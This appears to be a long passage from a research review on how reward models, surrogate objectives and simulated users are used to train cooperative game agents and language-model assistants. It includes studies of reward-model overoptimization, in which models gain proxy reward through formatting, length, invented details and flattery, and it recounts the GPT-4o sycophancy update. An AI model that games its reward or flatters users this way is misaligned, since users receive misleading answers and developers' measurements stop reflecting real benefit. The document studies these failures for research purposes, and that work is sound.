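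The trained agent had an accuracy of 0.88 on the card task, against 0.82 for the next best method. On a second puzzle, about the weights of blocks, it scored 14.1 against 9.6. Its partner in every test was the language model GPT-4o. Formulas produced the scores, and in some tests a language model read the dialogue to determine what the agent had decided. No people played with the agent or rated it. They might appreciate a partner that catches their mistakes, or they might feel ignored, like the Hanabi player who complained that Other-Play threw away his information.

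### Which surrogates raised ratings

The table compares the experiments in which people rated the agents or stated a preference, leaving out *AvE*.

| Surrogate | Result with people | Ratings or preference | What the designers had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human gain | Win rate 4 to 5 points lower, possibly by chance | Up 1.1 to 1.6 points out of 5 | Players' goals, a reward for each, and a program that imitates people |
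| Behaviour shaping, controls hidden | More soups in 4 of 5 kitchens | Preferred in the same 4 | Three cooking actions |
| Behaviour shaping, person in control | Regression holds the score constant | Up 1.4 to 2.1 steps out of 21 | Three cooking actions, and each person's settings |
| Influence reward with steering | Higher score in 4 of 12 comparisons | No clear improvement | Positions of players and objects |
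| Empowerment for code | Suggestions accepted 31% more often | Preferred by 14 of 18 | Human-written programs and a language model |

Agents trained on human gain or user control received higher ratings without raising the team's score. Both objectives include information about what the players themselves want. The influence reward includes no such information, and agents trained on it achieved better scores without clearly better ratings. This pattern is plausible but rests on very few experiments, which used different games, scales and comparison agents.

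Information about people's wishes was quick to collect, since surveying 30 players or choosing between "encourage" and "discourage" takes minutes. Knowledge of the task was harder to provide. Gao and colleagues needed a strong agent, a good imitation of human players and a list of rewarded events that would be useless in any other game. For Hanabi, a designer would first have to find out what players want besides points. The code assistant needed the least task knowledge, but it relied on a large body of human work that already showed which steps are routine.

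None of these teams trained a series of agents with increasing weight on the surrogate and had people rate each one. Doing so would show at what point a higher surrogate score stops bringing better ratings. Gao and colleagues came closest when they varied α, but those agents played only with the imitation program, not with people.

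## Reward models fitted to human judgements, in experiments and in deployed assistants

Developers fit a reward model to people's judgements, such as which of two examples they prefer, so nobody has to work out beforehand what makes a good partner. Language-model assistants are usually trained with this kind of reward, and researchers have measured the effects of optimising more strongly for it.

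### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a person watches two clips of an agent, A and B, and picks one. The network assigns a reward to every step, and R(A) and R(B) are the totals for the two clips. To connect these totals with the person's choice, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Here P(A) is the probability that the person prefers A. In the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

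If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole collection is the product of the individual probabilities. Training looks for the network weights that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimize:

loss = −Σ [ μ_A · ln P(A) + μ_B · ln P(B) ]

The sum runs over all pairs. If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. For a tie, both are ½.

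Suppose a person compares two short Hanabi clips. In A the agent plays a card that its partner has just hinted at, and in B it discards the card. The network gives A a total reward R(A) of 1.0 and B a total of 0.2, so P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. The slope of the loss with respect to R(A) is P(A) − μ_A, where μ_A is 1 if the person picks A and 0 if they pick B. The slope is therefore −0.31 for A and 0.69 for B, so the unexpected answer changes the network more than twice as much as the expected one. A step of size 1 after the unexpected answer would move the totals to 0.31 for A and 0.89 for B, and P(A) would drop to 0.36. In practice each step is much smaller and also shifts the rewards of every clip that resembles these two.

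The loss depends only on the difference between the totals, so the rewards have no natural zero. The more people agree, the larger the fitted difference. If 69 percent of people choose A, the best-fitting difference is 0.8. A reward model fitted to pooled answers gives the same difference whether everyone mildly prefers A or people form two groups who want different partners, with 69 percent strongly preferring A and the rest strongly preferring B.

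### A few thousand answers about robots and video games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss to train agents that never saw the true score of their task. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent practised and maximized the reward that the network predicted.
2. The program picked pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, and sent them to a person to compare.
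3. The network updated its predictions to fit all the answers so far.

The researchers trained several networks on different samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. They also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 and reduces the effect of a single mistaken answer.

The contractors who did most of the judging took three to five seconds per comparison. They made 700 comparisons for a typical simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, so each task or game took between half an hour and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. At the time, five hours of work at the US minimum wage cost about $36 and the computing for an Atari game about $25, so saving more human time would not have cut the total cost by much.

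With 700 answers, the robotics agents came close to agents trained on the true reward. Results in the Atari games were mixed. In Qbert, the agent didn't get past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than a standard agent trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run.

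In one of their control experiments, the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning of training, and agents often behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Human error can't be the reason, because a program that knew the true score made the comparisons. The comparisons covered only the clumsy play of an untrained agent, so the reward model had to extrapolate to everything the agent learned later.

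### Marking progress and mistakes with a partner

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the judges did not take part in the task, and the agent had no partner. In Hanabi, a clip of one or two seconds would show at most one move, which is too little to judge a hint, because its value depends on how the other player interprets it. Whole games are also hard to compare, because the cards and the human player's actions differ from one game to the next.

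In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) avoided comparing separate games. Their agents act in the Playhouse, a simulated set of rooms with furniture and toys. A person asks questions or gives instructions, such as "take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub", and the agent answers or carries them out. The agents first learned to imitate people who had played both roles.

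Raters then watched recordings and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake, such as picking up the right object or dropping it on the floor. They placed 5.1 million marks over 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 14 per episode. These episodes contain about 30,000 hours of play, compared with the few hours of judging that an Atari game needed.

The team treated every mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment in the same episode. Let U(t) be the network's estimate of how well things stand at time t, given everything that has happened so far. For an earlier time t and a later time t′, with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the loss is in effect

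−ln σ(U(t′) − U(t)) if the marks between them show progress

−ln σ(U(t) − U(t′)) if they show mistakes

The team left out pairs of moments that had both kinds of mark between them. To give the network more examples of failure, they sometimes swapped an episode's instruction for one from another episode, so that sensible behaviour was wrong for the new instruction.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in the estimate:

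rₜ = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Over an episode these changes add up to U(end) − U(start). An agent that picks up an object, drops it and picks it up again therefore gains nothing from the repetition, provided the network gives the situation the same score both times. The handoff bonus in Overcooked, by contrast, could reward repetition.

For practice, the program replayed the instructions a person had given in the same rooms and let the agent act freely. This requires no live partner, but a recording can't answer a question or react to what the agent does. The agent therefore learns to follow instructions but learns little about how it and a partner can adapt to each other.

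In live five-minute sessions, people judged 89 percent of the trained agent's interactions successful, which is 92 or 93 percent of the human success rate (the paper reports both figures). The agent did significantly better than one trained only to imitate people, and finished sooner. For a tower-building task, the team collected new episodes and marks after the first round of training, updated the reward model and trained again. The second agent improved on the first and scored higher than human players.

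The raters judged progress towards the goal, and the people in the live sessions reported only whether an interaction had succeeded. Neither group said whether they trusted the agent or wanted to play with it again. The DeepMind team also warn that people may mark a necessary setback as a mistake, which would teach the agent to be short-sighted.

### How well cheaper tests tracked live evaluation

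Live evaluation of one agent took about 2,200 episodes, or over 180 hours of play. The same team's companion paper, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), checked how well three tests that need fewer resources reproduce the ranking of agents from live evaluation.

| Test | How it works | Human raters | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation accuracy | How probable the agent finds the actions that people took in recordings | None | 0.46 |
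| Scripted tasks | A program gives an instruction and checks the result | None | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | The agent takes over partway through a recorded scene, and people watch what it does | Needed, but for less than a sixth of the time | 0.81 |

The published p-values imply that about 19 agents took part, more than twice as many as in the 2025 Hanabi study. Imitation accuracy is a weak guide partly because it counts every action equally. Grasping the right object may decide whether a task succeeds, but it happens once among hundreds of moments when the agent does nothing. Live evaluation is also biased, because people tend to give easier instructions to less competent agents.

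The scripted tasks also provide a rare direct test of training agents to maximize a measure that correlates with human judgement. The DeepMind team trained agents on the scripted rewards for six tasks, including lifting objects, counting them and naming their colours. These agents did well on the scripted tasks but scored poorly when people judged them on the varied requests in the test suite. The correlation of 0.64 had held among agents trained in other ways, so a developer could have used scripted scores to weed out weak agents, but training on those scores produced agents that could do little beyond the scripted tasks.

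### When the person's own moves are part of the reward

In a team, people may have preferences about what both players do, and the agent can't show them examples without filling in the person's half. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, study this case. Their reward model has the form

r(s, a_H, a_R)

where s is the situation, a_H the person's action and a_R the agent's action. The comparison loss stays the same, but each clip now contains two players. If it shows the person doing something they would never do, their answer reveals little about how the agent should behave with them.

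The researchers varied how many ways of playing the person was willing to follow and access to the person's policy, meaning the share of training episodes in which the person's real actions were available. They adapted three existing algorithms to simulated driving and to walking robots whose joints they divided between the person and the agent. Programs supplied both the person's actions and the preferences, so no people took part in training.

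All three algorithms learned best when the simulated person stuck to one way of playing and supplied actions throughout. Performance was much worse when the agent lacked these actions and assumed random ones. In one robot task, the actions were available for the first 100,000 steps, a tenth of the training, and performance fell sharply when they stopped. Performance was also lower when the person switched among three ways of playing.

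A reward model saves people from judging every move, but a collaborative agent also needs a partner to practise with. Full access to a human partner would require that person to play through millions of steps, which would again demand too much of people's time. Random actions are the worst plausible substitute. Bhambri and colleagues suggest imitating the person instead, which leads to simulated partners.

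They also asked 20 people to cook a soup with a helper in a version of Overcooked. When participants could choose how to respond to the helper, only six adapted to it, and two of those finished. The ten who ignored its help and fetched their own bowl all finished. When participants followed a fixed plan, everyone finished, in an average of 46 seconds instead of 93, and with less frustration. The plan also told them what to do, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a predictable routine from that of instructions. Still, the results suggest that an agent should learn how its partner already likes to work, because many people won't adapt to the agent.

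### How the true score changes as training continues

Collecting enough human ratings to track an agent throughout training is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to most of these labels. They then optimized a language model's answers for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

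They measured the distance from the original language model as d = √KL, where KL is the divergence between the new and old probabilities of answers. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

R(d) = d · (α − β · d) for picking the best of n answers

R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d) for reinforcement learning

The parameter α drives the initial gain, and β determines how quickly it wears off. The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

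With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = 2. Because the divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, reaching that peak means choosing among about 150 answers. The gain would fall back to zero at about 24 million answers. Picking the best of a few candidates therefore applies only mild optimisation pressure, much like choosing among finished agents, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy and can go much further.

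Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty acted only like early stopping and did not measurably raise the gold score at a given distance. The formula also predicts that dividing the same total distance into k rounds, with new labels collected for each, would raise the final score by β · d · ln k if α and β stayed the same. This would explain why the Pong agents needed continuing feedback, although the researchers did not test the prediction.

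*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, found that a curve of the same form also fitted the results of methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Updates from 2026

The 2022 experiments did not yield a clear rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat possible answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, of which a share p suits any given prompt. They prove that the true gain is at most

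σ · √(2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) })

where K is the allowed divergence. Either too little optimization or too few comparisons can hold the gain down. Developers who move further than about ln(pM) from the original model risk optimizing for the reward model's mistakes.

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels instead of people. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57 percent for growth in proportion to M. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0 percent, so the exact shape is less certain than the steep decline in returns. If the gain were strictly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 40 percent, and a further tenfold increase would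 add 9 percent. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

Recent training runs differ on whether the true score falls after its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. They measured the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not confirm:

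1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

If the proxy rises by two standard deviations and the gold score by one, the gold score's gain as a share of the proxy's is 0.5. After 600 steps, this share ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across four combinations of language model and reward model. The gold score levelled off, falling at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. If the penalty works like early stopping, as it did in the 2022 experiments, the plateau may be the peak of the curve found in those experiments.

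*Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader uses to check each answer. In a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72 percent. In a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. These tests used different kinds of questions from those in training, a setting where an imperfect reward can do more harm.

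According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Khalaf and colleagues found in 2025 that picking the highest-scoring of several answers with an imperfect reward model doesn't always lead to improvement followed by decline. It can also produce steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm. Errors do harm only when they favour some answers over others, and the pattern depends on how common the favoured answers are among the high scorers.

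### What reward models pay for

Wang and colleagues also examined which habits earned reward without improving the gold score. They edited answers to remove one habit at a time, such as headings and bullet points, and rescored them. For one combination, formatting accounted for 35 percent of the unconfirmed gain. In another, answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Formatting also became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training in three series of publicly released assistants (Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3).

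The researchers then tested flattery and invention by asking 300 factual questions, sometimes suggesting a wrong answer, and 300 questions about studies, towns and other things that do not exist. They built both a policy and a reward model from each of two language model families, Qwen and Llama.

| Language model | Reward model | Plain questions left unanswered | Invented details | Shift towards a suggested wrong answer |
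|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none yet | 10% | 83% | 57 points |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% | 49 points |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% | 52 points |
| Llama | none yet | 21% | 95% | 64 points |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% | 67 points |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% | 60 points (few answers) |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, so the models trained on it invented more details. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that sounded careful, and the models trained on it explained how to look things up instead of answering. Both reward models were 79.8 percent accurate on held-out comparisons, so their accuracy did not predict these opposite effects.

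The results for flattery were different. Both reward models gave about the same reward whether or not an answer repeated the user's mistake, although the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for answers that did. Training neither increased nor removed the tendency to repeat mistakes, which was already strong. Training increases a fault that the reward model rewards, but leaves it in place if the reward model neither rewards nor penalizes it. An assistant that becomes more flattering during training has therefore probably received some reward for flattery.

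### Wrong predictions of approval, and approval that misleads

The experiments with gold reward models define the gold score as the truth. With real people there is one more step, because what they approve of may not benefit them. If all three quantities are on the same scale,

predicted approval − benefit = (predicted approval − approval) + (approval − benefit)

The first bracket is a prediction error, which more comparisons, larger reward models and fresh labels can reduce. They don't reduce the second bracket, because a perfect reward model would still reproduce people's misjudgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* names this second problem as the main limitation of its experiments, and gives the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

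Checking a sample of the agent's output during training can limit prediction errors. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy's score with the gold score for a random share of answers, and subtracted a penalty when the proxy had scored an answer much too high. With the expected penalty held constant, judges preferred the model's answers about 4 percentage points more often when 20 percent of answers were checked with small penalties than when 2 percent were checked with large ones. Each training run produced 307,200 answers, so if people did the checking, they would have to check 61,440 answers per run at the 20 percent rate. Human checks also wouldn't catch flattering answers that the checkers liked.

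On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

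Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The user trial could detect a prediction error because it tested whether people still approved of the model after training. They did, which points to a gap between approval and benefit. OpenAI did not publish a version trained without the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed to the problem is unknown.

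*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people received flattering or less flattering AI responses about conflicts with others. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Flattery made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the flattering responses as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured intentions, not whether people later made up, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. Still, a reward model trained on these ratings would favour the assistant that left people less willing to repair their relationships. The 2026 finding on user approval and disempowerment is consistent with this.

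Developers can tell the two failures apart by collecting both a rating and an outcome for the same new output. If people rate it lower than the reward model predicted, the model needs better data. If they rate it as highly as predicted but make worse decisions afterwards, more ratings of the same kind won't help, and the reward has to include the outcome or a judgement that people make later. The second failure is harder to identify in a card game, because enjoying the partner is a large part of why people play. The Hanabi player who scored twice as much with Other-Play but preferred SmartBot misjudged their own interests only if they were playing mainly for points.

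## Simulated people as training partners and as judges

A reward model can replace people's ratings, but a collaborative agent also needs a partner to practise with. That partner can be a human model, which is a program that acts as a person would. In games, the human model usually supplies only the partner's moves, and the agent still trains on the game's score. Developers of language-model assistants often simulate the judge as well, using one language model to write the user's messages and another to grade the conversation.

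### Imitation partners in Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, started this line of work in Overcooked. They recorded pairs of people cooking together and trained a network to predict each person's next move, a method known as behavioural cloning. The network's training minimizes

loss = −Σ ln p(mₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the situation at time t and mₜ is the move the person made. The finished network, h, then takes one seat and learns nothing further. In the other seat, the agent a learns to maximize J(a, h), the average score of the two together.

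The researchers fitted a second imitation network to separate recordings and kept it for testing. Agents trained in self-play or in a population scored very well with agents like themselves, but they did significantly worse than the agent trained with h when the second network was their partner. A study with real people showed the same pattern less strongly, so the test with the imitation network exaggerated the advantage of training with h.

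People don't all cook alike, and a single imitation network tends to blend their styles. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, therefore trained the GAMMA agent with the kind of generative partner model that PIP, the burrito-game agent, later used, in which a short list of numbers, z, stands for a style of play. The model's training maximizes, in effect,

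E[ Σ ln p(mₜ | sₜ, z) ] − β · KL( q(z | game), N(0, 1) )

The first term measures how well the model reproduces the recorded moves. The second keeps the lists it derives from recorded games, q(z | game), close to a standard normal, N(0, 1), so that a random draw from N(0, 1) gives a plausible new style. The recordings can come from people or from trained agents. If there are only a few human games, the designer can draw z mainly from the region where those games lie. Teams of people and agents scored higher when the agents had trained this way, whether the model had learned from recordings of people or of agents.

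These results concern scores. The best evidence that imitation partners also affect preference comes from Strouse and colleagues, whose participants preferred the behavioural-cloning agent to an equally productive one, for unexplained reasons. However, they liked fictitious co-play, which uses no human data, even more.

### Human models for Hanabi

A network trained to imitate human Hanabi players plays worse than they do. One unusual move leads to a position that isn't in the training records, where the network's predictions are even less reliable. The networks that Dizdarević and colleagues fitted to their full collection of two-player games averaged about 19 points with copies of themselves, compared with 23.4 for the people in the published sample, and scored zero in 11 to 18 percent of games. With three players, the networks scored zero in 66 to 76 percent.

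Human-regularized search improves weak moves while keeping the human style. For each possible move m, it estimates by simulation how many points Q(m) will follow, and then chooses moves with probability

π(m) ∝ π_human(m) · e^(Q(m)/λ)

where π_human comes from the imitation network. Suppose people would make move A 60 percent of the time, B 39 percent and C 1 percent, and that B is worth one point more than A and C two points more. With λ = 1, the search picks B 61 percent of the time and C only 4 percent, so it prefers the better of the two common moves. With λ = 0.2, it picks C 79 percent of the time and no longer plays like a person.

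*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, the 2022 work that matched Hanabi agents with strangers online, used this idea in three steps. First, the researchers used the search to build models of human players at different skill levels. They then trained an agent to partner with these models, penalizing it for departing from human-like play. Finally, they ran the search again during games with people, to handle positions that training had not covered. With a varied group of players, the agent scored higher than human experts, although experts still scored higher when they played with other experts. In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with this agent and with one trained simply with an imitation network, and they scored higher with the search-based agent.

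Dizdarević and colleagues built their human models as test partners for other researchers' agents. There are two models for two-player games and two for three-player games. Each began as an imitation network and then continued training in self-play with the loss

(1 − λ) · L_game + λ · KL(π_imitation, π_model)

L_game falls as the score rises, and the KL term keeps the model close to the imitation network. This extra training removed almost all the failures. The two-player models averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points and scored zero in at most 0.1 percent of games.

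To check that the models still played like people, the researchers compared them with records of human games. On games held back from training, the two-player models' most probable move matched the person's move 63 percent of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points below the imitation networks they came from, so the gain in skill came with some loss of likeness to people. The models gave hints on 45 and 48 percent of the turns when a hint was available, compared with 47 percent for people. They also had about as much information as people did about the cards they played. No one has yet played with the models, and Dizdarević and colleagues call such an experiment the ultimate validation.

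An entrant's agent plays 1,000 games with the models over the internet. The researchers don't release the models, so entrants can't train with them. The table gives the first two-player results. "Prediction loss" is the average of −ln p over the moves people made in unseen games, and lower is better.

| Agent | Human games used | Average score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 4 | none | 21.0 | 1.33 |
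| Trained with an imitation network | 1,858 | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.0 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.9 | 7.81 |
| Imitation, then self-play with KL penalty | 1,858 | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | none | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.1 | 0.86 |

Predicting human moves and playing well with models of people are different skills, since an agent can make moves that no person would choose and still be easy to play with. The agent that predicted people best had the lowest score, and across the seven agents, the correlation between score and prediction loss was only 0.17.

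The Off-Belief agent's lead over Other-Play matches the 2025 rating study, in which people scored higher with the Off-Belief agents and liked them better. Other-Play had ranked higher in inter-algorithm cross-play. The human models therefore seem more useful as test partners than a mixture of other AI agents, although a single pair of methods is weak evidence.

### A partner that never loses trust

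The Hanabi records come from members of one website who share a family of conventions. In the published two-player sample, every game scored at least 13 points. These players had little reason to doubt their partners, whereas the people who played with the Other-Play agent in 2021 saw it ignore their hints, and some stopped trying.

Dizdarević and colleagues point out that their models use the whole history of a game and can therefore respond when a partner uses different conventions. But the models can only have learned responses that occur in the human records or in self-play. Self-play rewards only points, so it doesn't train a model to play as a discouraged person would.

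One way to describe the missing behaviour is to let the person's move depend on their trust in the partner, c, as well as on the history h:

p(m | h, c)

People trust a partner less after it makes a baffling move, and they may then give fewer hints or ignore the partner's hints. If trust is high in nearly every recorded game, the records can't show how people play when it falls. An agent trained with a simulated person built from those records loses points for the direct damage of a baffling move, but not for the hints a real person might later withhold or ignore. The agent may therefore make such moves too often.

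Records of people playing with AI agents would contain some of this behaviour. The games analysed in *The Convention Gap* are one source, though two players dominate them. The games in Siu and colleagues' study would be better, because each block of four games comes with ratings of trust and teamwork. Nobody appears to have built a Hanabi partner that loses trust, so the effect of using one is unknown.

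### Rewarding a reply for where the conversation ends up

A message in a conversation, like a hint in Hanabi, may prove useful only later. If someone asks for help with an essay, asking who will read it may lead to a good essay sooner than writing a complete draft, which may need several rounds of correction. But the draft looks more helpful than the question, so an assistant trained on ratings of single replies would learn to write the draft.

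Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, address this by simulating what happens next. A language model plays the user and knows the user's goal g. After each candidate reply, the program continues the conversation several times and averages the results:

reward(reply) = E[ R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation | g) ]

R combines task success with a language model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. The question about readers gets a high reward if the simulated conversations that follow it end well.

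The researchers tested their assistant with 201 human judges. It raised user satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent. In earlier tests with simulated users, language-model judges had rated its interactivity 46.3 percent higher, but interactivity is a different measure from satisfaction. The researchers compared complete training methods, so the results can't show how much the quality of the simulated user mattered.

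### The same assistant trained with different simulated users

In May 2026, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, isolated this factor. They trained copies of one small assistant, with 3 billion parameters, and changed only the simulated user. All the main simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter language model:

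- The basic role-player follows instructions to act as a user with a given goal, and writes every message itself. Its instructions come from CollabLLM.
- The role-player with a real opening starts from the first message of a recorded conversation and invents the rest.
- The role-player with personas also receives a random description, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors.
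- The fine-tuned simulator learned to predict the users' messages in about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. It also learned when users stop. It starts from a real opening message too.

In each training conversation, the simulated user and the assistant exchanged up to five messages each. Two language models then graded from 0 to 10 how well the conversation met the user's goal, which was visible to them but not to the assistant. The assistant learned from the average of the two grades. The grading instructions also came from CollabLLM, but this setup graded each conversation as a whole and did not run separate simulations for each reply.

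One training run used about 96,000 conversations. People in the later experiment took a median of 78 seconds to write a message. At that rate, writing five messages in each conversation would have taken people about 10,400 hours, not counting time spent reading or grading. The simulation took about three days on eight graphics processors.

Suh and colleagues first tested the assistants on WildBench, 1,024 tasks drawn from real conversations. Each task has a checklist of about 11 requirements, and three language models that were not used in training voted on whether the reply met them. The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person talked to two unnamed assistants at once for at least five turns. After every message, they chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from it. Every pair of assistants received at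 least 450 choices. In the table, 50 percent means a tie with the original assistant.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | Wins over original, WildBench | Wins over original, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
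| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Participants showed no detectable preference between the original assistant and the one trained with the basic role-player, which they chose 46.5 to 54.9 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original (54.3 to 61.8 percent), and chose it over the one trained with the basic role-player 57.3 percent of the time (53.4 to 61.1). They often described its replies as personal and attentive to context, though some found them too long. They more often called the assistant trained with the basic role-player stiff and heavy on bullet points.

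The fine-tuned simulator's assistant beat the role-player's assistant in 63.9 percent of WildBench comparisons, but in only 57.3 percent of comparisons judged by people. The choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the difference. On WildBench, the two assistants differed most in creative writing, by 12.9 percentage points of checklist items, and not significantly in mathematics or programming. The test with people consisted only of writing, which should have widened the gap between the assistants. People's choices may be noisier than a checklist, which would pull the win rate towards 50 percent.

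### A large gain that people did not notice

Suh and colleagues also had each assistant talk to simulators it had not trained with. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, based on later conversations with newer ChatGPT models. The table gives average grades from 0 to 100, under the same grading scheme as in training.

| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
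|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-player improved by 20 points when tested with that same role-player, which would look like a great success to a developer who tested no further. Its gain shrank to 12 points with the fine-tuned simulators, and it had no measurable gain with people. Role-players are cooperative and predictable, so the assistant had learned to handle only a narrow range of behaviour.

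Suh and colleagues suggest that tests with unfamiliar simulators can be a practical proxy for success with people. Such tests ranked the assistants correctly here, but a 12-point gain came with no visible preference among people, so the size of a gain in simulation is a poor guide to whether people will notice it. One possible reason is that the assistant had learned to please the graders. The experiment held the graders constant, so it tests simulated people as partners more thoroughly than as judges.

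Using a larger language model to role-play users did little to improve the resulting assistants. Suh and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter model with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the assistants won 60.0 and 63.3 percent of WildBench comparisons with the original assistant, about the same as before. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the figures were 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 percent. A more capable model may write more fluently without writing more like a user. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate users, and a larger model may learn to do that better.

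Developers would like to recognize a good simulator without training an assistant and recruiting hundreds of people. The researchers compared the simulators' messages with real ones on nine measures. How closely a simulator matched real users in message length, meaning and when it ended the conversation broadly predicted whether it produced a better assistant, but how closely it matched them in word length and capitalization did not. Role-players almost never ended a conversation, so an assistant trained with them has little chance to learn that users leave.

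A simpler method may do as well as any of these simulators. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on single replies within recorded conversations, with no simulated user. On WildBench, this assistant tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3 percent of comparisons, and beat all the assistants trained with role-players. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. People never compared the two assistants, so the benefit of simulating whole conversations over learning from recorded ones remains unproven.

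The human experiment could also have hidden some of that benefit, because both assistants continued from whichever reply the person had chosen. If one asked a useful question, the other could use the answer in its next reply. Participants also judged the assistants reply by reply, not after a separate conversation with each. The researchers trained only one assistant of each size with each simulator, so the confidence intervals don't cover chance differences between training runs. The same order did appear on WildBench when they started from a smaller assistant with 1.5 billion parameters.

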